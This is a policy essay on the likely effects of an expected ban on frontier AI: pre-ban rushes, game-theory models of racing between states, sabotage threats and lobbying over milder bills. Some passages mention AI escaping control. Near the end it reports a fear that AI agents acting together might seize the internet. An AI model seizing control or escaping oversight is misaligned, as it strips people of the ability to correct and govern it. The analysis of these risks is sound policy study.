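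Norman and Schlenker therefore followed the betting on the bill for about a year and a half and found that oil futures fell on days when its chances improved. Lemoine had avoided prediction markets because few people traded on them and those who did might have been watching energy prices when they placed their bets. Norman and Schlenker reply that the effect was even stronger on days with large changes in the odds, which came from committee meetings scheduled well in advance. They estimate that the debate over the bill increased oil consumption by 8 to 27 million tonnes, or one to three days of world use. They inferred this amount from prices, so it is less certain than the direction of the effect.

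Because the bill failed, no later cut in emissions made up for the extra fuel use. Similarly, if an AI bill led developers to hurry somewhat and then died in committee, no later restriction would make up for the faster development. The effect on AI would probably be harder to detect, though, because an oil trader can respond within minutes to a five-point change in the odds of a bill passing, while no developer would reschedule a training run over a change that small.

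### When people prepared instead of rushing

American power companies had years to burn extra coal before the Acid Rain Program capped their emissions of sulphur dioxide. President George H. W. Bush signed the program into law in November 1990, but it didn't apply to the dirtiest power stations until January 1995, and most of the rest had until 2000. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, and some coal contains much more sulphur than other coal. The theory of the green paradox predicts that before 1995, mine owners would cut prices to sell more coal, and power stations would burn more of it and choose coal with more sulphur.

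*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested all three predictions against monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. As predicted, the price fell. Coal on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price instead of one fixed by a long contract, cost about 9% less in 1990–92 than in the three years before. The discount on high-sulphur coal also grew by about 40%. This is stronger evidence than the general fall in price, because high-sulphur coal is the kind that the new law would make hardest to sell. The general fall comes from comparing two periods, with no unaffected group of mines as a control.

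Di Maria and colleagues compared coal use at the stations due to come under the cap in 1995 with coal use at stations in the same states that were not. They found no statistically significant increase at the affected stations between the signing of the law and the end of 1994, though their estimates are not very precise, and a rise of about 10% in 1991 or 1992 would be within the margin of error. However, affected stations that bought over 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their coal use by roughly 14% to 17% relative to the others.

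The prediction about dirtier coal was wrong. From 1991 the affected stations bought spot coal with less sulphur than before, a fall of roughly 5% to 7% relative to the comparison stations. Their operators seem to have been testing the fuels they would need in 1995. The change was clearest in states where regulators had to approve compliance plans in advance, apparently because managers who had to show how they would meet the limit preferred to start early.

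Most stations also could not easily burn more coal. Many were old and already ran close to full capacity nearly all the time, and four years was too short to justify enlarging a station that would soon face a cap. Contracts averaging about ten years fixed much of their coal supply. Di Maria and colleagues warn that other fuel users may have more freedom than these stations did, so the result does not show that the green paradox is harmless.

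Investors can also pull out of an industry before a rule takes effect. The Green Fiscal Policy Network summarises a study that used two models of the energy economy to weigh this against the green paradox. In a wide range of future climate policies, expecting a policy reduced emissions overall before it started, because investors stopped putting money into coal power stations. This result fits the earlier data-centre example, though it was modelled rather than observed.

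### What made a rush large or small

Researchers tend to study bans that they suspect of backfiring, so rushes are probably rarer than this selection of cases suggests. The cases also differ too much to give a formula for predicting rushes. But in all the large rushes, people could finish something valuable before the ban took effect. A laboratory with a device ready could test it within weeks, and a landowner could hire a digger. A power station could burn more coal only if it had spare capacity and could buy the extra fuel.

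The size of the rush before a ban does not depend simply on how much notice people get. The power companies used their four years partly to experiment with cleaner coal, which they could hardly have done in ten weeks. But the nuclear laboratories had almost 21 months before the 150-kiloton limit, and the United States was still holding large tests in the final month. People with long notice may carry on as usual for most of it and then hurry at the end.

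AI developers fall between the weapons laboratories and the power stations. Like power stations, they cannot add capacity quickly, but they can move chips from serving customers to finishing a model. The cases fit the earlier conclusion that, as a ban approached, developers would mostly speed up nearly finished work rather than start new frontier projects.

The size of the expected loss also matters. Landowners in North Carolina did less early cutting after officials reduced how much they would lose if a woodpecker lived on their land. Similarly, an AI developer would have less reason to rush before a short pause than before a permanent ban. Supervision during the notice period may also help, judging by the power stations that had to get their plans approved. The Sanders–Casar bill requires companies to submit plans too, but only after its pause ends, so the requirement would not restrain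 a rush beforehand.

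## Why rivals may race or threaten force as a ban approaches

Much of the value of a better AI model comes from having it first, so developers and the governments behind them have to watch their rivals. As a ban approaches, each rival has reason to hurry, both because it fears for its unfinished work and because it wants to be ahead when development stops. One that expects to end up behind may try to hold the other back by sabotage or force. Nobody has yet reported a state doing this because of an expected AI ban, so the evidence consists of mathematical models, older arms races and official statements.

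### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Opponents of a ban often argue that racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, because if the United States stopped and China didn't, China would win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theory model to find out when racing is the best choice. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, so the work comes partly from supporters of a ban.

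In the game, two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead in compute, research and economic size. The winner's advantage, W, is how much more a safe win is worth than a safe loss. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control of the AI, C, is on the same scale, so C = 4 means a catastrophe would be four times as bad as a safe win is good. Both states suffer this harm, whichever caused it. Technological uncertainty, σ, is how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. If σ is small, the front-runner almost certainly wins.

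In this model, a state that pauses cannot cause a catastrophe, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one. Roussel and colleagues chose the exact figure themselves, but support it with surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. Racing also makes a state faster. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's odds of winning are multiplied by exp(0.15/σ).

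Take two states that are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Racing against a paused rival multiplies the odds by about 4.5, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If C is 4, winning by racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 on average, because of the risk of catastrophe. One state can then expect the following:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
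| This state races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause, since doing so would lower its payoff from 0.50 to 0.20. But if the rival is racing, a state that pauses will probably lose and could still suffer from a catastrophe the rival causes, so it does better to race too. Each state's best choice is to do what the other does, so a mutual pause depends on each trusting the other to keep it.

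With these settings, the formulas in the paper's appendix give a trust problem when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, even if they know the race may end in catastrophe. Above 8.9, both pause, because a catastrophe would be so bad that neither wants to add to the risk, even if the other is racing.

A fourth outcome, where only the laggard races, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2.5. The front-runner does best to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, which is worth the risk. If C were 4, the laggard would pause too. A clear lead can therefore make a mutual pause easier than between equals, provided the laggard fears the risk enough.

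The limits of the trust problem move a good deal when the assumptions change, as these results for two level states show:

| Change to the example | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage cut to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty doubled | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk from racing doubled to 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

The last row looks odd because a more dangerous race makes a state less willing to pause alone. This happens because a racing state goes faster the more risk it accepts, so doubling the risk makes a racing rival very hard to beat. In practice, cutting corners on safety may save less time than this assumes.

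The pause in this model is also milder than many proposed bans. One of the two states still eventually builds superintelligence safely, which is why a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each. A permanent ban would rule that out. If such a ban were worth only half as much to each state as the pause, C would have to reach about 3.6, instead of 1.6, before neither state wanted to break it.

In practice, leaders will act on how large they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024. The trend does not seem to have reached President Trump, who dismisses the concern and whose agreement a halt would need.

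### What a date adds

In this model, states choose only once, and timing plays no role. But an approaching ban has a starting date, which can make a lead more valuable. Normally a rival might close a six-month lead in about a year. If a ban freezes development for ten years, whoever leads when it starts may keep that lead until it ends. The last months before the ban are then unusually valuable, especially to a rival close enough to overtake the leader.

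Navies faced a similar freeze in 1921. The United States proposed that the main naval powers stop building battleships and fix the ratio between their fleets largely according to the ships they already had. Japan had commissioned the battleship Mutsu less than three weeks before the talks opened in Washington. American negotiators argued that the ship was unfinished and should be scrapped. Japan kept it, and in return the United States and Britain could each have two more new battleships.

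A ban could also make winning the race worth less, perhaps much less if it permanently prohibited the system that everyone was racing to build. Gan's model of competing AI companies gives some idea of how much each effect could matter. In the main case, three companies each put half their compute into research, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival to the main commercial prize by 2.5. The chance of catastrophe is 75%, which Gan takes from a scenario and does not present as a forecast.

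If a head start becomes twice as decisive, the companies put 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81%. If instead the prize is a quarter of what the companies have at stake, rather than half, they put about 8% into research and the risk falls to 49%. Gan did not model a ban, but a ban that locked in the ranking would resemble making a head start more decisive, and one that devalued the prize would resemble reducing its share of the stakes. The Sanders–Casar bill, which includes a temporary pause and a permanent ban, might do some of each.

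A rival that is behind may welcome a ban if the leader is pulling away, because a freeze stops the gap from growing. It would prefer a ban on the leader alone, which would let it catch up. MIRI estimates that China could do so within about six months. A leader that expects to be overtaken would want everyone to stop immediately. Two rivals could both accept a ban but disagree about when it should start, and each would have reason to improve its position while they argued. This is conjecture, since no two governments have yet negotiated over such a date.

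### Whether rivals can see each other stop

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. His answer describes a trust problem, which inspections might be enough to solve. Journalists often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* does. In a true prisoner's dilemma, Hassabis would keep going even if he were certain that everyone else had stopped, so a ban would need penalties as well as inspections.

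Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study how the timing of information affects such a race. In their model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from what it has built. They note that the players could also be states, such as the United States and China.

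If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where getting further ahead of a rival that has stopped no longer brings enough extra profit to justify the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then want to stop too.

If a firm stops and its rival is slow to learn of it, the firm loses ground and the danger continues until the rival finds out. With a long enough delay, both firms may race until disaster, although other outcomes are possible. In the paper's numerical example, the delay must average more than 15 times the expected time to disaster, so slow news alone would rarely be enough to cause such a race. But the example assumes that disaster comes quickly and that the firms care a lot about the future.

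Distrust does more damage. Suppose each of two firms suspects that the other might never stop, whatever happens. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, they might stop together immediately or race to the end. If trust is high, firms that are both willing to stop almost always do.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop together, until the news becomes fast enough to help. If both firms plan to stop on an agreed day, quick information gives each a reason to carry on for a while and check that the other has really stopped. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. They can still stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 times the expected time to disaster. With faster news they can't, and stopping becomes their best choice again only when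 the delay falls below about 0.6 times that period.

The first day of a ban is such an agreed day. If inspectors were only partly ready, each side might keep training while it waited to see whether the other had stopped. This finding depends on a narrow range of assumptions, but it suggests that inspections would have to be fast as well as credible.

Gan's results give less reason for hope about voluntary restraint. A rule that made all three companies spend the same share of their compute on research would stretch the period of fastest progress from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If one company slowed to that pace on its own, its rivals would cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk would still be 57%. A promise by all three to slow down would not hold either, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each would gain by speeding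 up again.

The two papers disagree partly because each company in Gan's model chooses one pace and keeps to it, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond when a rival cheats or stops. Each company in Gan's model also takes into account only a third of the danger it adds by rushing. Real developers can react to one another, but they may take months to find out what a rival is doing, so their behavior probably falls somewhere between the two models.

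Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord calls for them to monitor their models and accept outside audits, but it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Each company would therefore gain as much from going faster as it did before.

### The commitment problem

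Some rivals might prefer to stop the other side rather than race it. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could agree to the outcome they expect and avoid the losses of war. One of his answers, which Robert Powell developed in 2006, is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The first has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 40% chance once its rival has a new technology. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, even if it won, so the first state can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war now. If it waits, its rival could expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and would refuse to settle for less. That would leave the first state with at most 50, so it does better to attack now.

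A permanent split of 65 to 35 would be better for both than fighting today. The rival would willingly promise it, but would have good reason to ask for more once it was stronger. In this example, the weakening state attacks because its chance of winning would fall by 30 points, which is more than the 20 points the two sides would lose between them in a war. If each side would lose more than 15 points, the weakening state would wait.

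A war between the United States and China could do far more harm to both than that, since each has nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to preserve its nuclear monopoly, although it could see that the monopoly would end. The commitment problem is therefore more likely to lead to less destructive measures such as sanctions, cyberattacks and sabotage, though any of these could escalate.

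A ban that both sides trusted would keep the balance of power from shifting, which would remove the reason to act early. But before a ban takes effect, a state might fear that its rival will pull ahead in the time left, cheat during the ban, or restart faster when it ends. Each fear is a reason to act while the rival is still weak enough to stop.

### Sabotage and military force

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can already stop one another from seizing control of AI. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. If one country tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, rivals could spy on the project and secretly disrupt its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks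 and finally bomb its data centres. The threat of these attacks is supposed to deter every country from trying.

As a ban approached, a threat of sabotage might discourage a last-minute rush, because rushing a training run achieves little if a rival will sabotage it. But the threatened side could respond by spreading its chips over more sites, hiding them or working faster. Rivals may also struggle to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Unlike a missile launch, which is visible within minutes, the last weeks of a training run may look from outside much like a busy month of running existing models for customers.

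The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails because data centres would not survive a surprise attack. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side has submarines and other forces that would survive one, so neither has to fire first. Friedman makes this objection to a similar idea in Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development for about a decade, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could easily destroy them. Friedman argues that such exposed and valuable assets invite a first strike, seizure, or rapid destruction during a false alarm.

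MIRI also accepts the use of force, but to enforce a treaty. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that superintelligence would kill everyone, so a government that understood this would have no reason to build it and every reason to help stop others. The remaining danger would be a country whose leaders thought, for example, that building it gave them a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It says the major powers should tell that country plainly that they would treat its project as a threat to their lives. If the country still went ahead, military action might be necessary, and even war if it chose to escalate.

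The argument depends heavily on the major powers already agreeing about the danger. If they do, they could probably deter a small country. But if one of the major powers wants to go ahead, the others would have to threaten war between nuclear states, and that threat may not be believable. Force would also be hard to justify during the transition period, because a state that trained a huge model would not yet have broken any rule.

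The website cites as a precedent the American strike of June 2025, which was meant to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Sanctions and the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, had already delayed the programme without ending it. The strike did not resolve the dispute either. A war in Iran was still going on in September 2026, when Trump and President Xi Jinping of China discussed it, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Iran is also a much weaker opponent than China or the United States would be, and new centrifuges are harder to hide than an algorithm that engineers already know.

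### Misjudging a rival

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Some official forecasts put the Soviet total at several hundred by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had been ahead all along, but it kept building, and by 1967 it had about a thousand Minuteman missiles alone.

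Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals' weapons programmes. The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, surprised the United States, and in the 1970s and 1980s Western governments failed to discover the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme. A government that knows this history may not be reassured when its spies find nothing.

An approaching ban would make such mistakes more likely. A company that hid its haste for domestic political reasons would also hide it from foreign governments. Opponents of the ban would have reason to exaggerate the foreign threat, as some supporters of more missiles did in 1960.

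Roussel and colleagues suspect that states would find it easier to pause if they were less sure who was ahead, because a state that knows its rival is close is tempted to cut corners. The Cold War missile gap is evidence against this. Uncertain officials planned for the worst forecast, and politicians found that it won votes. Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out both effects because it treats each state as a single rational player.

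### What the United States and China would have to settle

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that two countries can fear the same disaster and still have no deal that both would accept. The United States and China would have to agree on who keeps the lead, who can see frontier research, who sets the limits and who inspects sites with military links. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues that Washington would refuse this, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

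Inspections can show whether a country is keeping to an agreement, but they give it no reason to stay in it once its interests change. Inspectors might also be spies. China's leaders might prefer weaker AI under their own control to a better system that exposed military secrets and limited the Communist Party's power. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would want something in return for helping to control chips.

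According to Friedman, Plan A's authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and their analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman recommends starting with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few dangerous abilities and limited access to declared civilian data centres.

The more the two governments fear losing control of AI, the less the division of benefits matters to them. In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, each would rather lose safely than have both race once C is above about 2.8. A government that put C above that level would accept a deal that left it behind, but if it put C at 1, it would insist on a good chance of winning. Friedman's objection therefore applies strongly to governments that mainly want to be ahead, and much less to those that seriously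 expect to lose control.

Public statements in 2026 suggest that both governments mainly want to be ahead. On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times accused the chief executive of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Friedman expects a similar reaction from Beijing. However, China's internet regulator has warned that AI might develop beyond human control.

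Before his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The two governments still set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

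In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

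Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

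According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. By that standard, a halt to frontier training would very likely be unacceptable to him.

None of these agreements limits the training of new models. If a ban becomes likely, one government could still use the incident channel to explain an escaped model or a failed test before the other mistakes it for an attack. But neither government would learn through the channel how close the other was to finishing its next model, which is what each would most want to know in the months before a ban.

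## Campaigns against a ban, or for a milder rule

A developer that fears a ban can try to stop the law from passing, which may cost far less than rushing. If a ban would cost it $10 billion, a $65 million political campaign would break even on average if it made the ban 0.65 percentage points less likely. Meta set aside about $65 million for the 2026 American elections. Other developers have proposed milder rules, and several have asked governments to slow the whole industry down. What the developers said and did is mostly on the public record, but their motives are partly guesswork. Much of the campaigning began as opposition to ordinary regulation, before Sanders and Casar proposed a ban.

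### Election money and state laws

Leading the Future, one of the largest campaign groups, started in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more safeguards.

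Meta later took back $25 million of its $65 million, according to a journalist quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi). The company's reasons are unknown, but the money may not have been helping it much, and an AI company's opposition might even win a candidate votes. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an NBC exit poll reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

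Industry groups have also tried to get Congress to override state laws, which are the only binding American safety laws for frontier AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an order threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome.

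In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Two technology trade associations supported the draft, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, ran advertisements against the override in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but argues that the override would make it do more harm than good.

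A federal override matters for a ban because a state could halt AI development without waiting for Congress. Thezvi notes that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place. A broad enough override could prevent such orders without mentioning a ban.

### Reasons for opposing a halt

The most common argument against strict rules is that China would win. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, said the United States should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

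Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this reasoning fails even if national security is all that matters. AI methods spread so quickly that moving faster doesn't secure a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Good rules need not slow companies much, since clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. A race without safeguards also gives more people, including a country's enemies, tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

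This is a good answer to people who oppose audits and incident reports because of China. It is a weaker defence of a ban in one country. A ban is meant to stop frontier development, so its supporters can't say it would barely slow anyone down. And if rivals can close a gap in months, a country that stops alone for several years will almost certainly fall behind. The same evidence weakens the case for racing, because a country that keeps going may not stay ahead for long. The argument about China is therefore strongest against a ban in one country and weakest against a halt that China joins.

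Some opponents worry more about what people would lose. A pause could delay medical and scientific advances, and companies tied to AI make up roughly 40% of the American stock market, according to Axios. Supporters of a slowdown reply that hospitals and businesses have barely begun to use existing models, so many of the benefits would still come. That is probably true for a short pause, but less so for a permanent ban.

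Others fear that a halt would give officials power they could use against companies they disliked. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon work in February 2026. In June it imposed export restrictions that led the company to withdraw two models until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Someone who takes the danger of AI seriously could still hesitate to give the same officials control over every frontier model.

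### How a milder rule can replace a stricter one

A milder rule can give politicians something to show worried voters, which makes a stricter one seem less urgent. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban would cost a developer $10 billion, and that a law requiring audits would cost it $1 billion but halve the chance of a ban. If that chance is 10%, the audit law reduces the company's expected loss from a ban by $0.5 billion, which is less than the audits cost. If the chance is 30%, the reduction is $1.5 billion, and the law is worth supporting. A company could therefore oppose audits one year and support them the next because a ban had become more likely, without changing its mind about safety.

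The White House's rules show signs of this. In June, Trump signed an order giving the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier version would have required 90 days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Advocates of the longer review now have to explain why 30 days isn't enough, which is harder than arguing for some review when there is none.

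A mild law can also lead to a stricter one. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a fairly demanding AI safety bill, in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that mainly makes large developers publish their safety policies and report incidents. Anthropic supported it, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. But Illinois has since required safety audits, and California has passed laws to check the auditors. Each step gave officials more information and staff, which would also make a ban easier to enforce. A clause overriding state laws would prevent much of this gradual tightening.

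### The accord, the Anthropic draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders introduced the ban bill, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page. The law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers of controls:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and are meant to keep them from hacking or gaining access they shouldn't have.
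- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would face no penalty. The text states only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the accord's steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Similar promises that President Biden obtained in 2023 did not prevent this summer's break-ins.

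The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would be binding. It grew out of the safety part of their June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes duties that increase with company size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. Those that had also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years would need a safety plan and a yearly audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether they were controlling the risks adequately.

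"Well enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill therefore bans no category of AI, and a model with a serious chance of causing a disaster could pass if its benefits looked large enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so more capable models would escape the rules as training methods improved. Even this milder law would give existing companies a year after it passed to publish their safety plans.

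The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only after finding again that the danger was present. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. But an order would apply to one developer, so its rivals could continue and might catch up, which would make it a poor tool for slowing frontier development as a whole.

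Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, defines a catastrophe in nearly the same way, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The main difference is that, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could do so. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

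| | White House Accord | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary promise by six companies | Draft under revision | Bill in a House committee |
| Outside checks | Auditor | Registered evaluators | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Who could halt a model | Only the company | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The commerce secretary, with review by a court |
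| State safety laws | Unaffected | Overrides rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and apparently state powers to suspend a model | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

Legal experts mostly found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock, who warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The AI policy lawyer Nathan Calvin objected that officials would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a halt would work, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

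Bullock also praised the draft for giving evaluators a continuing role and better access to information. Requiring a judge makes sense if you don't trust the president to use an emergency power fairly, and after the events of February and June, Anthropic has more reason than most companies for that distrust. But a judge who needs two weeks to hear the evidence may be too late to stop a model that has already escaped.

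On 18 October Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and said the company would revise it and review the damage thresholds. The Russian article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reports that Sacks made the opposite criticism, warning that the draft would cover too many start-ups.

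So far, neither the accord nor the draft seems to have displaced stricter proposals in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is making the FRONTIER Act tougher and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The midterm results probably explain this better than anything the companies did. The accord has had more effect on the White House, which can now cite it in response to calls for a law.

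### Developers who ask to be slowed

Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". In June, Anthropic had already become the first leading developer to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

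The letter asks for much less than a ban: it calls for governments to prepare to slow development later, if necessary. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Others are more frightened. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, but warned that the number changes from day to day.

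On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development. According to CNA, he feared that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet within a year, possibly within six months. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the essay the same day.

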